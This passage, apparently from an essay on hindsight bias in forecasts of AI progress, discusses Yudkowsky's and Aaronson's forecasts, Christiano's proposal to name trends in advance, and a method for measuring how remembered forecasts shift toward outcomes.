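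One of Yudkowsky's defenders was even more generous, and would have called the curve nearly vertical even if getting from the village idiot to Einstein took another ten years, two theoretical breakthroughs and a long slump in AI research. Almost any history would meet that standard. Another defender argued, more usefully, that AI could barely reason until December 2024 and might reach Einstein's level within a couple of years, in which case the chart would seem accurate. That forecast was made before the result, and in mathematics it looks good.

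Of the four mistakes, Yudkowsky clearly avoided false memory, since he admitted the error and corrected a critic who was excusing him. His claim to have won is closer to a timing excuse. Hindsight affected his critics too. One wrote that the post had always been wrong and that they had failed to notice, which is how a surprising result often comes to seem obvious. Yudkowsky had written about this research himself in *Hindsight bias*, a post that retells the Gurkha experiment.

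### Finding a smooth trend afterwards

In 2021, Yudkowsky complained that people who expected gradual progress had been surprised by AlphaGo and had later found some measure on which it fitted a smooth trend. He wrote, "There's always a smooth abstraction in hindsight," and said there would be one when the world ended too.

He was right that finding such a trend afterwards proves little. Suppose there are ten plausible measures of progress, each with an independent one-in-five chance of staying smooth. The chance that at least one stays smooth is about 89%. Someone who picks a smooth one afterwards will seem to have understood what was happening, even though they would probably have chosen wrong beforehand.

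Christiano's answer was to name the trends in advance. If Yudkowsky thought smooth trends were less common than Christiano did, they should disagree about some of them and could bet on those. Christiano guessed, for example, that the value of machine translation would roughly double each year rather than grow tenfold. He also said that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim afterwards that the world had looked the way he said it would. This rule is fair to both sides, because a forecast that both theories make can't be evidence for either.

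### Being wrong without a lesson

Some people still don't think the timing of AI was predictable, even in hindsight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. He described his uncertainty as being "in the exponent", because he didn't know even roughly how many years it would take. In *On being wrong about AI*, he admits that he should have taken seriously the chance that AI would start to transform the world within a decade or so. But he still knows of no principle that would have told him what would happen, because researchers don't yet understand the methods well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

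This avoids treating the outcome as inevitable, but it could also be a way of avoiding blame. According to Roese and Vohs, people who feel responsible for a failure tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew all along. There were some clues. Ray Kurzweil had forecast rapid progress by extending trends in computing, although Aaronson thought his dates were too precise to come from a sound method. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Peter Norvig said he also doubted Kurzweil's reasoning, but that many of Kurzweil's predictions had done better than his own. In 2014, Aaronson himself had wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet.

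Aaronson does fault his own reasoning, because he had demanded evidence from people who expected dramatic change but not from people who expected things to stay the same. Some arithmetic supports this criticism. If he had spread his belief evenly over factors of ten, from one year to 10,000 years, he would have given superhuman AI a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance within a century. Taking his uncertainty literally would have given him good reason to prepare for early AI, even though he couldn't have known it was coming.

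### When is a revision honest learning?

People should update their forecasts when they learn something, so a changed forecast is not a sign of hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn that contains an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance that the fifth ball is blue is 50%. The fifth ball turns out to be blue. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance that the sixth is blue is now 4/7, or about 57%. It is reasonable to raise the estimate for the sixth draw, but it would be hindsight bias to remember having given the fifth a 57% chance of being blue.

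The same rule applies to AI forecasts. When Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding to 2028, his earlier date was already on record, so people can dispute the change without relying on anyone's memory of what he first predicted. It would be hindsight bias if he now said he had expected 2028 all along.

Learning and false memory can also occur together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people learned the true values of some objects. They then misremembered their earlier guesses as closer to the truth, but they also made better guesses about new objects. A forecaster might therefore remember past forecasts as better than they were while becoming more accurate. The false memory does harm if it also makes the forecaster too confident, by hiding past surprises that should have led to wider ranges.

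### How to test AI forecasters

To find out whether AI forecasters have this bias, researchers need to compare people's dated forecasts with what they later remember predicting. Surveys by AI Digest and the Forecasting Research Institute already contain many of these forecasts. Researchers could ask the participants, without warning, to recall their original answers before seeing the records.

For questions about dates, let f be the year someone predicted, r the year they remember predicting, and o the year in which the event happened. The shift towards the outcome is

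b = (r − f) / (o − f)

A b of 0 means perfect memory, and 1 means that the remembered forecast matches the outcome. If someone predicted 2050, remembers saying 2044, and the event happened in 2026, the remembered date has moved 6 of the 24 years toward the outcome, so b = 6/24 = 0.25. Ordinary forgetting would push b above zero in some cases and below it in others, so an average clearly above zero would suggest a bias. The measure works only for forecasts that missed by several years, because when the miss is small, a one-year memory error can produce a large b.

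People also tend to give middling answers when they forget their forecasts, which could look like hindsight bias if the outcomes were middling too. So the researchers should include some milestones that came early and some that came late, and ask some people to recall their forecasts before the outcome is known. They should ask about ranges as well as central dates. If the original 90% ranges contained the outcome half the time but the remembered ones contained it 80% of the time, people would be forgetting how overconfident they had been. The researchers could then check whether the people whose memories had shifted most gave the narrowest ranges in their next forecasts.

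Excuses for missed timing forecasts need a different test, which has to start before the deadline. Forecasters would write down what they would conclude if the event hadn't happened by their latest plausible date, and how they would judge a rival whose forecast missed by the same amount. Comparing these answers with what they say after a miss would show whether they accept an excuse for themselves that they had refused a rival.
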